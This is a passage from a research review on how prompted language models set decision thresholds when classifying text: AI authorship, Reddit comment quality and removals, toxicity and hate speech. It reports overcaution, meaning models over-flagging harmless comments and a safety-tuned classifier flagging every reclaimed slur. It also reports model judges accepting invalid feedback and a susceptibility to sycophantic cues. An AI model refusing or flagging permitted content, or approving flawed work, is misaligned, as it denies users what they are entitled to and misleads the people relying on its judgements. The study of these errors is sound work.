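The chats contained ordinary cues of vocabulary and style that the models failed to use. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe. Laubrock found that most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and nouns in the chats as signs of AI writing, but the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. The models may have relied on an outdated association between AI writing and formal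 prose, but the study could not test this.

### How post-training changes the judgement

Laubrock tested whether the training that makes a model a cautious assistant also lowers its sensitivity, by giving the same plain prompt to each base model and its post-trained version. Sensitivity was lower after post-training in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change in d′ was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11), and it was −0.29 when averaged over three wordings of the prompt. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three wordings.

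For models with released intermediate versions, most of the fall came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations. Later training on preferences usually added little to it.

To find out where the change happened, Laubrock copied internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. In the middle of the network, copying the states for the words of the text made almost no difference, but copying the states for the question and answer cue after the text changed the results. On the textbook summaries, copying the fine-tuned model's states at those positions into the Apertus base model lowered its d′ from 0.43 to −0.42. Copying the base model's states into the fine-tuned model raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly changed how the models used their representation of the text, although in the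 lower layers of Apertus it had also changed the representation itself.

Post-training can also improve judgements. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements about geography were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0 and d′ of 0.80 and −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus, which was the highest value the test could register.

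The training data may explain the difference. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of both models and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The search matched fixed word patterns, so it could have missed some requests.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 extra examples in which the model judged who had written a news text. The table shows the d′ of the model's answers after fine-tuning.

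| Texts judged | No extra examples | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News like the training examples | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on a small number of correct labels greatly improved the answers about news and textbooks, although the model's representation of the texts, as measured by probes, hardly changed. The same training made the answers about chats worse than chance, because some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. The same could happen to a classifier trained on one community's preferences and then used on another. Labelled examples in the prompt also helped, but less. Sixteen examples reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, but two examples hardly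 helped.

In Cacioli's study, by contrast, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B had almost the same sensitivity on factual questions, but their criteria differed by 0.48. The tuned model was more lenient, so the result does not support the idea that assistant training makes models reluctant in general. However, the study compared only one pair of models, its scoring method missed many correct answers, and the log-probability of an answer partly reflects how fluent it is. Together, the two studies suggest that post-training can change either sensitivity or criterion, and that the direction of the change depends on the task.

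### What happens when the prompt states a base rate

A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should say yes less often when the thing sought is rare. With equal-spread normal curves, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the base rate. On a balanced test this is 0. Because d′ is in the denominator, a judge who can barely tell the classes apart should react more strongly to the base rate than one who can tell them apart well. GPT-4o's estimated criterion of 0.83 would be the best one if about 38% of the comments were valued, a share well below the true 50% but far above the 5% in its prompt.

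Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, it did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. On average across all 72, c changed by 1.19, while d′ changed by only 0.14 and in no consistent direction. Stating a base rate can therefore make a model look much more or less conservative while leaving its ability to tell the classes apart almost unchanged.

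The size of the shift was often wrong. An ideal judge who trusted the sentence would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models shifted the log-odds by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models shifted them by 3.67 to 10.93, and the amount varied from text to text. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still shifted them too little, by 1.21. The shift also depended on the sentence's wording. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it was 10.65 when the sentence gave the AI share first but 5.61 when it gave the human share first.

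Post-trained models overreacted partly because they gave more extreme log-odds to everything. Measured relative to how much each model's log-odds differed between texts, the effect of the base rate still grew with post-training in most families, but by less.

Other instructions may not work like a base rate. When Cacioli told models to answer conservatively, the two instruction-tuned models refused 8% to 11% of the questions. Their criterion moved by at most 0.11, and their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. An operator who tells a model to be stricter or more generous should check both error rates, since the instruction may affect how well the model judges as well as how often it says yes.

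It is unknown whether GPT-4o has information about a community's taste that it does not use in its VASTU answers. The benchmark's closest equivalent to a probe is BERT with its own weights frozen, which has an AUROC of 0.63, or a d′ of about 0.47. The probes for AI authorship did far better, even on chats of 25 words. BERT is much smaller than GPT-4o, but its low score suggests that a community's approval is harder to detect from a text than AI authorship, and that a better threshold would still leave many errors.

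## Do prompted models lean the same way in other classification tasks?

On the VASTU benchmark, prompted models rejected most of the comments that communities valued. Prompted models also tend to answer "yes" too rarely when "yes" means that a comment is undesirable. GPT-4o and similar models miss more than half of the comments that moderators removed. This is evidence against a general tendency to disapprove of Reddit comments, which should lead the models to flag too many for removal. In some other tasks, however, prompted models answer "yes" far too often.

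### Removal decisions on Reddit

*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), a study of comment removals, is the closest counterpart to VASTU. It used 150,000 comments from 15 subreddits, dating from 2016 and 2017 like VASTU's. Moderators had removed about half of them. Each model received a comment, along with the one before it in the thread and the subreddit's rules, and had to answer True or False to whether that comment was undesirable.

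The researchers fine-tuned three small language models with LoRA, separately for each subreddit. They prompted the large models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Cohere's Command R+) without fine-tuning them. The table shows averages over the 15 subreddits. Its last column is an estimate calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (removed comments flagged) | Kept comments flagged |
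|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-NeMo, fine-tuned | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 22% |
| Mistral-NeMo, prompted | 61.3% | 81.5% | 27.2% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8% | 76.3% | 44.7% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 65.8% | 77.0% | 43.3% | 12% |
| Command R+, prompted | 60.5% | 85.5% | 22.8% | 3% |

Zhan and colleagues summarise the trade-off by saying that small models lead by 22 points in recall and large models lead by 8 points in precision. No single large model shows both gaps. The 8-point lead in precision comes from Command R+, which found less than a quarter of the removed comments. The 22-point gap in recall matches the difference between Mistral-NeMo and an older release of GPT-4o. The newer release in the table trails Mistral-NeMo by 33 points in recall and also has slightly lower precision.

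The two Mistral-NeMo rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same underlying model. Fine-tuning raised its sensitivity (d′) from about 1.0 to 1.5 and lowered its criterion (c) from about 1.1 to zero. One would expect a neutral criterion after training on data in which half the comments were removals.

GPT-4o's d′ was about 0.95 and its criterion was 0.61. With a neutral criterion, its accuracy would rise only from 66% to about 68%, so most of its accuracy deficit comes from being worse at telling the two classes apart.

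A model's lean can be arbitrary when it can't do the task. Before fine-tuning, the other two small models were both close to chance, but Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 61% of the removed comments and about the same share of the kept ones, while Gemma-2-9B flagged almost nothing.

### Short comments and rare removals

Zhan and colleagues looked more closely at the errors on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. For a comment of 19 words, the median length there, they put the probability of a false positive at about 0.6 for the small models and 0.4 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the probability of a false negative at about 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. These figures probably describe how each model's mistakes divide between the two kinds. They can't be ordinary error rates, since the small models classified 91% of this subreddit's comments correctly. Command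 R+ had a false-positive figure of 0.65, which is hard to reconcile with its precision of 95% on the same subreddit.

The small models were thus more inclined to flag short comments that moderators had kept. One flagged "Very succinctly stated", a reply to a comment of more than 300 words, but none of the three large models did. Some apparent false positives, however, may be comments that the moderators overlooked. Small models flagged short comments about "deltas", the forum's awards for changing someone's mind, and the training data contained nearly identical comments that moderators had removed.

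The large models caught undesirable comments about war, political controversy and gender that the small models missed. However, Zhan and colleagues had selected comments that at least one small model got wrong, so this sample favours the large models.

The researchers also tested Mistral-NeMo and GPT-4o on samples from r/changemyview and r/AskReddit in which only 1%, 5% or 10% of the comments had been removed. Mistral-NeMo's AUROC was 0.78 to 0.79 and GPT-4o's was 0.68 to 0.70. These results add little to the balanced test, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate and the models' average accuracies on the balanced data for these subreddits were already 0.78 and 0.68.

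Precision depends on the base rate. If moderators removed 5% of comments, then at the average error rates in the table, they would have removed only about 16% of the comments that Mistral-NeMo flagged and about 14% of those that GPT-4o flagged.

### The lean varies by community and by release

GPT-4o leaned different ways in different subreddits, though the prompts differed only in the subreddit's name and rules. In r/askscience, it flagged 13% of the removed comments and about 5% of the kept ones. In r/science, it flagged 72% of the removed comments, but also about 45% of the kept ones.

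A model update can also shift the lean. Between the May and August 2024 releases of GPT-4o, recall fell from 55.7% to 44.7% while precision rose from 73.6% to 76.3%. This corresponds to the criterion rising from about 0.35 to 0.61 while d′ stayed close to 1. Across all subreddits, the August release missed 2,166 comments that the May release had flagged correctly.

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) had earlier reported the same thing for GPT-3.5. Between the model's March and June 2023 releases, median recall across subreddits fell from 63% to 40% and median precision rose from 75% to 83%. A rough calculation from these medians gives a d′ of about 1.1 for both releases and a criterion that rises from about 0.2 to 0.8. Operators therefore can't assume that a prompted model's error rates will stay the same after an update.

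### Earlier studies of rule violations

Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 95 subreddits, aiming for 500 removed and 500 kept comments from each. The prompt included the subreddit's description and rules. The June release had a median accuracy of 64%, and 87% of its errors were failures to flag a removed comment.

GPT-3.5 rarely flagged comments in r/askscience, but its judgement wasn't worse than chance. The researchers describe its accuracy there, 38%, as worse than a coin toss. Its recall was 11% and its precision 87%, which would give an accuracy of about 55% if the test were balanced, so the sample must have contained about twice as many removed comments as kept ones.

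In some communities, the model's errors leaned the opposite way. In r/NSFW_GIF, a forum for sexual images, 68% of the errors were false positives, often because the model flagged sexual content that the community wanted.

Kumar and colleagues then tried the method on new comments from 62 subreddits in late 2023, when moderators were removing about 2% of comments on average. Average recall fell from 43% to 29% and precision from 83% to 6%. Accuracy rose to 90%, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached about 98%. Precision was low partly because moderators don't see or act on every violation. Two researchers who reviewed the errors on r/worldnews agreed with GPT-3.5 on 48% of its false positives.

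*LLM-Mod* (Kolla, Salunkhe and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, found a similar tendency to leave posts unflagged. The study gave GPT-3.5 the rules of several subreddits and 744 posts to judge. The model flagged 43.1% of the 144 posts that broke the rules and left alone 92.3% of the 600 that followed them.

The two sets of posts were very different, which makes these rates hard to generalise. The rule-following posts were popular posts from six subreddits. The rule-breaking posts covered five subreddits, only two of which were among the six. The researchers found 36 of the violations on Reddit, wrote 47 themselves, and had ChatGPT generate 61, avoiding violations that a keyword could reveal. GPT-3.5 did about equally badly on all three kinds, flagging 42%, 38% and 48% respectively.

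Kolla and colleagues found that the model did well when a violation had typical wording, such as "what if" in a forum that bans hypothetical questions. It did worse when it had to judge whether a poster held the opinion they described. It also flagged a harmless pun about being gay, so a model that misses most violations can still be too strict about a sensitive subject.

### Replies that spread misinformation

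More recent models also miss comments that do something wrong in a less obvious way. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims, divided equally among comments that expressed belief in the claim, comments that corrected it, and others. They prompted seven models without examples and fine-tuned two encoders, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The table shows some of the F1 scores with general labels, where belief was labelled "spreads misinformation".

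| Model | F1 for belief | F1 for corrections | F1 for other comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompted | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Lee and colleagues don't report false-negative rates, but their F1 scores put bounds on them. With three classes of equal size, Sonnet 4.6's F1 of 0.17 means that it missed roughly 70% or more of the belief comments. RoBERTa missed at most 65%. Haiku 4.5 missed somewhere between about 39% and 80%, a range too wide to show which way it leaned.

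The label's wording made a large difference. When the researchers used narrower labels for each topic, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for a claim about California's water, Sonnet 4.6's F1 for belief rose to 0.72 on the water claim, 0.46 on a health claim and 0.47 on an immigration claim. They chose these labels after studying the annotated comments, so the improvement may be smaller on new comments.

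Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's reluctance to say that a comment spreads misinformation to safety training. Sonnet refused outright in only 5 of 900 calls, so refusals can't explain its low score. The definition of belief may explain some of the low score, because it included ridicule and political humour about the claim that Donald Trump had told people to drink bleach. A model could reasonably label a joke as not spreading misinformation.

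### Toxicity, harassment and hate speech

Prompted models flag much more when asked whether a comment is toxic and given a definition of the word. Kumar and colleagues used Google Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The models rated comments from 1 to 10, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each model. On 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, Google's Gemini Pro had a recall of 86% and a precision of 64%, so it wrongly flagged nearly half of the non-toxic comments.

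When the researchers removed the definition from the prompt, GPT-3.5 went from flagging too many comments to flagging very few. On the same 1,000 comments, its recall fell from 84% to about 13%, its precision rose from 69% to 85%, and its false-positive rate fell from about 38% to between 2% and 5%. If the researchers kept the same cut-off, the model may simply have rated every comment lower without the definition.

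The choice of model matters too. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) gave three models the same prompt, which asked whether YouTube comments contained cyberbullying, harassment or harmful language. Claude 3 Opus missed 28% of the harmful comments and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the rest. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 12.5% and wrongly flagged 9.5%. Their d′ values were similar, at about 2.6 and 2.5, so the two models differed mostly in criterion.

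The best-documented over-flagging involves implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred without slurs or other obvious words. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared recall with precision, because recall is higher only when a model flags more texts than are actually hateful. For Mixtral-8x7B, recall exceeded precision by 20 to 50 points on one dataset, depending on the prompt format. LLaMA-2-7B also over-flagged, but GPT-3.5 was roughly balanced. The false positives included neutral sentences that mentioned both a vulnerable group and a sensitive subject, such as a news item about vandals attacking the home of black women.

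These models are old, but newer ones still over-flag. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 comments that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Swear words only partly explain over-flagging. When Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on harmless comments in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, about half of its false positives contained no offensive term. Their test had no toxic comments, so it can't show whether GPT-4o produced more false negatives than false positives.

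Prompted models don't always over-flag when they classify hate speech, though. In *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, prompted models missed many of the hateful ones, while the best fine-tuned models found about two thirds. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the dialect correctly but often mistook implicit attacks for humour or satire.

### Judges that accept too much

Developers also use language models to check the work of other models, and these judges can err strongly towards approval. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested model judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so a developer who relied on them would overestimate how good the feedback was.

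The table below lists the two error rates for several tasks. The criterion values are estimates that again assume equal spread. A positive value means the model answers yes too rarely.

| Prompted model | What "yes" means | "Yes" cases missed | "No" cases accepted as "yes" | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | The community valued the comment | 71% | 13% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | The comment is undesirable | 55% | 14% | 0.6 |
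| GPT-3.5 | The post breaks a rule | 57% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The comment is harmful | 28% | 2% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The comment is harmful | 13% | 9% | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, with definition | The comment is toxic | 16% | 38% | −0.3 |
| GPT-3.5, without definition | The comment is toxic | 87% | 2–5% | about 1.5 |
| Judges of program feedback | The feedback is valid | under 4% | over 75% | below −1.2 |

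GPT-4o was conservative both when "yes" meant approval and when it meant disapproval, so a general tendency to judge comments negatively can't explain why it rejected so many valued ones. It is more accurate to say that models tend to give the answer that suits an ordinary item unless something clearly points to the other answer. Most comments are neither among a forum's best nor against its rules, and most feedback that a competent model writes is probably valid. However, this account doesn't fit Mixtral's over-flagging of hate speech, and it doesn't predict how much a definition or a change of model will shift the criterion.

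A prompt that treats neither answer as the default would help to test this idea. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) came close in *The Gray Area*, where they asked models whether a Reddit comment should be approved or removed. On cases where moderators had disagreed with each other or overruled a bot, Llama 70B typically matched about 53% of human removals and 49% of human approvals, a very small lean towards removal. But these cases were unusually hard, the model did little better than guessing on them, and nobody asked it the yes-or-no question of whether the same comments broke the rules.

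## Why do prompted models reject comments that a community values?

To find out which valued comments prompted models reject, Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes on VASTU, along with its explanations. Many of the rejected comments were short, casual or rude, and the researchers suspect that safety training led the model to reject them. The available evidence points more towards two other causes, which make each other worse. The prompt described valued comments as the top 5%, and the model had too little information about each community to identify them.

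### What GPT-4o got wrong

The 150 mistakes, ten from each subreddit, came from GPT-4o with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks a model to reason step by step. Two researchers separately read 50 of the explanations and noted recurring reasons, such as "lacks context" and "hostile tone". They settled their disagreements in a shared codebook, which one of them applied to the other 100. They found six types of mistake. The comments in this table are invented examples.

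| Type of mistake | Invented comment | How the model might misjudge it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong community norm | r/2007scape: "Relax, 92 is half of 99." | Rejects it as false or irrelevant, though players know that level 92 takes about half the experience points of level 99 |
| "More effort is better" | r/personalfinance: "Pay off the card first." | Rejects it as low effort |
| Missing thread context | r/IAmA: "The second one, obviously." | Rejects it as unclear |
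| Wrong standard of evidence | r/AskHistorians: "Records clearly prove that peasants never left their villages." | Accepts it because it sounds authoritative |
| Humour or sarcasm | r/Futurology: "Great, now my toaster can have opinions too." | Takes it literally and rejects it as off topic |
| Profanity penalty | r/DIY: "Holy shit, that is a clean joint." | Rejects it as unprofessional |

Mistakes about evidence and humour can be false negatives or false positives, while the other four types are all false negatives. Goyal and colleagues say the preference for effort and the profanity penalty are especially common, but they give no frequencies, so we can't tell what share of the rejections each accounts for.

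When GPT-4o made these mistakes, its prompt also left out the subreddit's name and description, as well as the parent comment (the one being replied to). Without that context, a model can hardly avoid applying the wrong norms or finding some replies unclear, so the test itself helped to create two of the six types of mistake.

The plain prompt may produce a different mix of mistakes. Reasoning prompts and prompts about human values lowered the false-negative rate by nearly 30 percentage points, so the plain prompt led to many rejections that this sample can't represent. The sample also leaves out correct answers. GPT-4o may have rejected many other short comments as "low effort" and been right about most of them. Its preference for effort would then be a useful rule that sometimes fails.

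### Why the explanations may not be the causes

Goyal and colleagues warn that the explanations are "self-reported reasoning" and do not establish what caused an answer. They told GPT-4o to think step by step and then predict, but their response template put the prediction before the reasoning. If GPT-4o followed the template, it wrote HIGH or LOW before it began to explain, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer.

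*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) found that a model's explanations can change more than its decisions do. The study tested GPT-4o and other models on 300 social media posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as expressions of pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. The models had to classify each use as reclaimed or derogatory, and those that could write explanations also had to give a reason.

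When Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt, the models used the definitions' vocabulary to justify both answers. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Different models also gave very similar explanations when their answers differed. GPT-4o's remarks about effort and profanity are a good source of hypotheses, but testing those hypotheses requires changing the comments or the model.

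### Safety training

Goyal and colleagues think the rejections probably come from safety training. They name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In their view, this leads models to confuse "desirable" with "sanitized" and so overlook the value of a low-effort joke or an edgy debate. This is a conjecture because they did not compare versions of a model with and without safety training.

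The profanity penalty is the most direct evidence for it. Chance and Chang's results also show that models are bad at recognising when offensive words are used in a friendly way. Cohen's kappa between each system and the community's majority judgement was between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For the n-word, nearly every system did worse than chance.

But Chance and Chang also paired four general-purpose models with moderation systems, and the moderation systems were not consistently worse. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, while WildGuard did worse than WildChat and flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. If safety training were the main cause of these errors, the moderation systems should have done worse in every pair, because they have the most of it. The comparison is imperfect because some of the moderation systems performed a different task, such as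 classifying whether a text was a harmful request.

Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, looked more directly at whether safety training affects classification. They had earlier asked GPT-3.5 to label posts about the Russia–Ukraine war on the Chinese platform Weibo as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. Experts who checked the labels changed many from neutral to pro-Russian. Rogers and Zhang then gave the same task to Llama-2, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5 and Falcon-7B. A previous study had ranked these four models by how often they refused to complete prompts that invited stereotypes, such as "why are older men".

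All four models labelled most of the posts neutral. Their bias towards neutrality followed the same order as their refusal rates, with Llama-2 highest, then Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. Two rankings of four models would match exactly by chance 1 time in 24, or about 4% of the time. However, the models differed only slightly in their bias towards neutrality, while they differed greatly in how often they refused. Falcon readily completed offensive stereotypes and was still almost as neutral as Llama-2, which suggests that most of the bias comes from something other than the tendency to refuse.

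The prompt may be one source of error. It defined neutral posts as factual updates that don't assign blame. A report that Hungary had rejected sanctions on Russian nuclear energy fits that definition, but the experts called it pro-Russian. The experts labelled the posts by correcting GPT-3.5's labels, so their judgements were not independent of the model's.

A preference for sanitised comments can explain only part of VASTU's results. GPT-4o did better than chance, which a model that judged comments only by whether they were inoffensive would not have done. A penalty for rudeness also affects only rude comments, but GPT-4o rejected an estimated 71% of valued comments, and it is unlikely that most valued comments in forums such as r/personalfinance and r/AskHistorians were rude.

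The conjecture also fits poorly with the finding that GPT-4o failed to flag more than half of the comments that Reddit moderators had removed. Some newer models, however, flag too many comments when asked about toxicity. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same question that crowd workers had answered about news comments. Haiku labeled 22% of the comments toxic and Sonnet 27%, while the crowd's majority vote labeled 7.6% toxic. Under-flagging is therefore evidence against the conjecture for GPT-4o, but not for language models in general.

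Post-training, which includes safety training, also shifts judgements in different directions in different models. In VASTU, models forecast whether a comment will do well, so general pessimism would produce more LOW answers. *OptimismBench* (2026) compared the forecasts of base models with those of their chat versions. Post-training made all five Qwen models more pessimistic, by 5.6 to 16.2 percentage points, and all four Llama models more optimistic, by 15.2 to 40.9 points.

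Post-training may still make models worse at predicting what people will like. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 for instruction-tuned models. This could explain a little of GPT-4o's low sensitivity, but not why most of its errors were rejections.

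A proper test would use models such as OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. Researchers could give every version the VASTU question and record how much more likely it was to answer HIGH than LOW. If Goyal and colleagues are right about RLHF, the criterion should rise during preference training, and rise more for rude comments than for polite ones.

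Laubrock used these versions to study judgements of AI authorship and found that most of the change came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. On textbook summaries, for example, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during supervised fine-tuning and was −0.44 after all the later stages. A similar result on VASTU would be evidence against RLHF as the cause, but not against safety training as a whole, because the example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning can include refusals and polite corrections. Researchers would then have to repeat supervised fine-tuning without those examples to test their effect.

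### A generic idea of quality

GPT-4o may instead be biased towards long, well-supported and formal comments, whichever community they appear in. Goyal and colleagues call this a generic "helpfulness" prior. Unlike a preference for sanitised comments, it would count against "Pay off the card first", which is short but inoffensive. It would also explain some false positives, such as comments in r/AskHistorians that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

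No single standard could work for all 15 subreddits. Goyal and colleagues used SHAP, which calculates how much each property of a comment contributed to a prediction, to see what their XGBoost model had learned from the votes. Words such as "I" and "me" raised the predicted value of comments in advice forums (by 0.098 on average) but lowered it in science forums (by 0.070). Words about reasoning, causes and certainty, which a generic standard of quality should favour, slightly lowered the prediction in both science and politics. These are correlations in a model that was often wrong, but they suggest that signs of careful thought don't reliably earn votes, even in serious forums.

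GPT-4o's results by topic fit this explanation less well. If it relied on evidence and formality, it should have done better on science than on gaming, where jokes and jargon matter more, but it did about equally badly on both. Perhaps GPT-4o recognised the right style in science comments but could not identify which were correct or interesting.

A generic standard also doesn't explain why GPT-4o labeled so few comments HIGH. A model that favors longer comments could still label the longer half HIGH. The standard affects which comments a model rejects, but something else must determine how many it rejects.

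Yue's study shows how to test whether a model relies on a particular feature, such as second-person words. Haiku called the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. Individual human raters flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

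Haiku's labels made toxicity seem to rise with depth in a thread because deeper replies use "you" more often. The crowd's labels showed a slight fall. Yue rewrote the second-person words in the third person and ran Haiku again, which removed two thirds of the false rise. Only the pronouns had changed, so this is much better evidence than an explanation from Haiku would have been.

The same method would work on VASTU. Researchers could remove a swear word, pad a short comment without adding information, or add a source, then measure how much the model's preference for HIGH changed. They would also need to estimate how much each feature matters to voters, since a model that penalizes padding or swearing exactly as much as the community does isn't biased. If removing swear words made little difference to the answers, both the profanity penalty and the safety explanation would look much weaker.

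### The "top 5%" in the prompt

The prompt specified comments in the "top 5% of upvotes", although half of the test comments were HIGH. The formula for the most accurate criterion, c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′, gives the effect this mismatch should have. If a judge believes that the base rate p is 5%, (1 − p)/p is 0.95/0.05 = 19. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses such a threshold as a likelihood ratio. The judge should therefore say HIGH only when evidence of the observed strength is at least 19 times as common among valued comments as among the others.

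Suppose the judge is as sensitive as ModernBERT, with a d′ of about 0.91. The criterion and the shares of valued and non-valued comments that the judge accepts are then

c = ln 19 / 0.91 = 3.24

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(0.455 − 3.24) ≈ 0.003

FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c) = Φ(−0.455 − 3.24) ≈ 0.0001

This ideal judge rejects 99.7% of the valued comments. The benchmark leaves out comments between the two classes, which raises the natural share of HIGH comments to about 7%. A judge that accounts for this still rejects 99.3% of the valued comments.

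The next table repeats the calculation for other beliefs about the base rate. The last column uses GPT-4o's estimated d′ of 0.57.

| Believed share of valued comments | Valued comments accepted, d′ = 0.91 | Valued comments accepted, d′ = 0.57 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 40% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |

Rejecting nearly every comment is the right policy for a judge that treats the prompt as accurate. In an ordinary subreddit, answering LOW to every comment would be correct 95% of the time, and a judge with a d′ of 0.91 could hardly improve on that.

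The models were much less conservative than this ideal judge. GPT-4o's criterion would suit a judge who believed that 38% of comments were valued. The same calculation gives 37% for GPT-5-mini, although it accepted only about 12% of the valued comments. If those estimates are right, the two models may have applied criteria that suit the same share of valued comments, and GPT-5-mini may have labeled fewer comments HIGH because it was worse at distinguishing valued comments from the rest. The estimates for GPT-5-mini are rough, however, because rounding in the published scores alone could put the 37% anywhere from about 32% to 40%.

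Other studies make it plausible that a phrase in the prompt has a large effect. Laubrock found that stating a base rate shifts a model's criterion and that most post-trained models overreact to the base rate. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), misleading cues in the prompt changed 5.3% of a base model's answers to questions it otherwise got right, and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that assigning a political persona can also change how much content a model calls hate speech.

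Still, the phrase "top 5%" can't be the only cause. The reasoning and values prompts also contained it, and models rejected far fewer valued comments with those prompts. Gemma-3-4B apparently remained cautious about answering HIGH even after fine-tuning on balanced data, which should have taught it that half of the answers were HIGH. GPT-4o was also conservative when classifying undesirable comments, so a model may apply its own base rate when the prompt doesn't suggest one.

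Adding a sentence to the plain prompt saying that half of the comments are HIGH would test whether the implied base rate explains GPT-4o's bias against answering HIGH. If it does, the model's two error rates should become roughly equal, at about 39% each, with d′ unchanged. If the rates barely move, this explanation is probably wrong. A second version could drop the "top 5%" and ask whether a comment would be well received, since a model may read the phrase as a demand for something exceptional even when the prompt states the true share. Both tests would be inexpensive, as Goyal and colleagues spent only about $250 on OpenAI's models for the whole study.

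Researchers could also avoid the base rate by showing the model two comments from one subreddit, one HIGH and one LOW, and asking which did better. Guessing would then be right half the time, and a bias against answering HIGH would have no effect. With a d′ of 0.57, GPT-4o should choose correctly about 66% of the time. The researchers would need to show each pair in both orders in case the model tends to choose the first comment.

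### Missing information

The model probably saw only the comment in the tests that produced the plain prompt's main scores, as it did when it made the 150 mistakes. The version of the plain prompt that Goyal and colleagues print includes the subreddit's name and description, but they report GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.58 and GPT-4o-mini's F1 of 0.38 for prompts without this information. GPT-4o's other published AUROC, 0.60, may be its score with the description.

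If so, the models had to predict a community's approval without information about which community it was. "Source?" might be welcome in r/askscience and annoying in r/2007scape, and a model given only that word can't determine which forum it came from. The trained classifiers didn't have this problem because each learned from one subreddit's votes.

Adding the community's description and the parent comment raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.62 and improved every other language model. But ModernBERT reached 0.74 without seeing the parent comment, so missing thread context can't explain why GPT-4o did so much worse. A description also leaves out much of what a newcomer would need to learn. For example, a game forum's description may not cover which jokes its members are tired of.

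Extra context can make some errors worse. When Yue showed Haiku the parent comment, the false rise in toxicity with reply depth grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. So an operator can't assume that a longer prompt will correct a bias.

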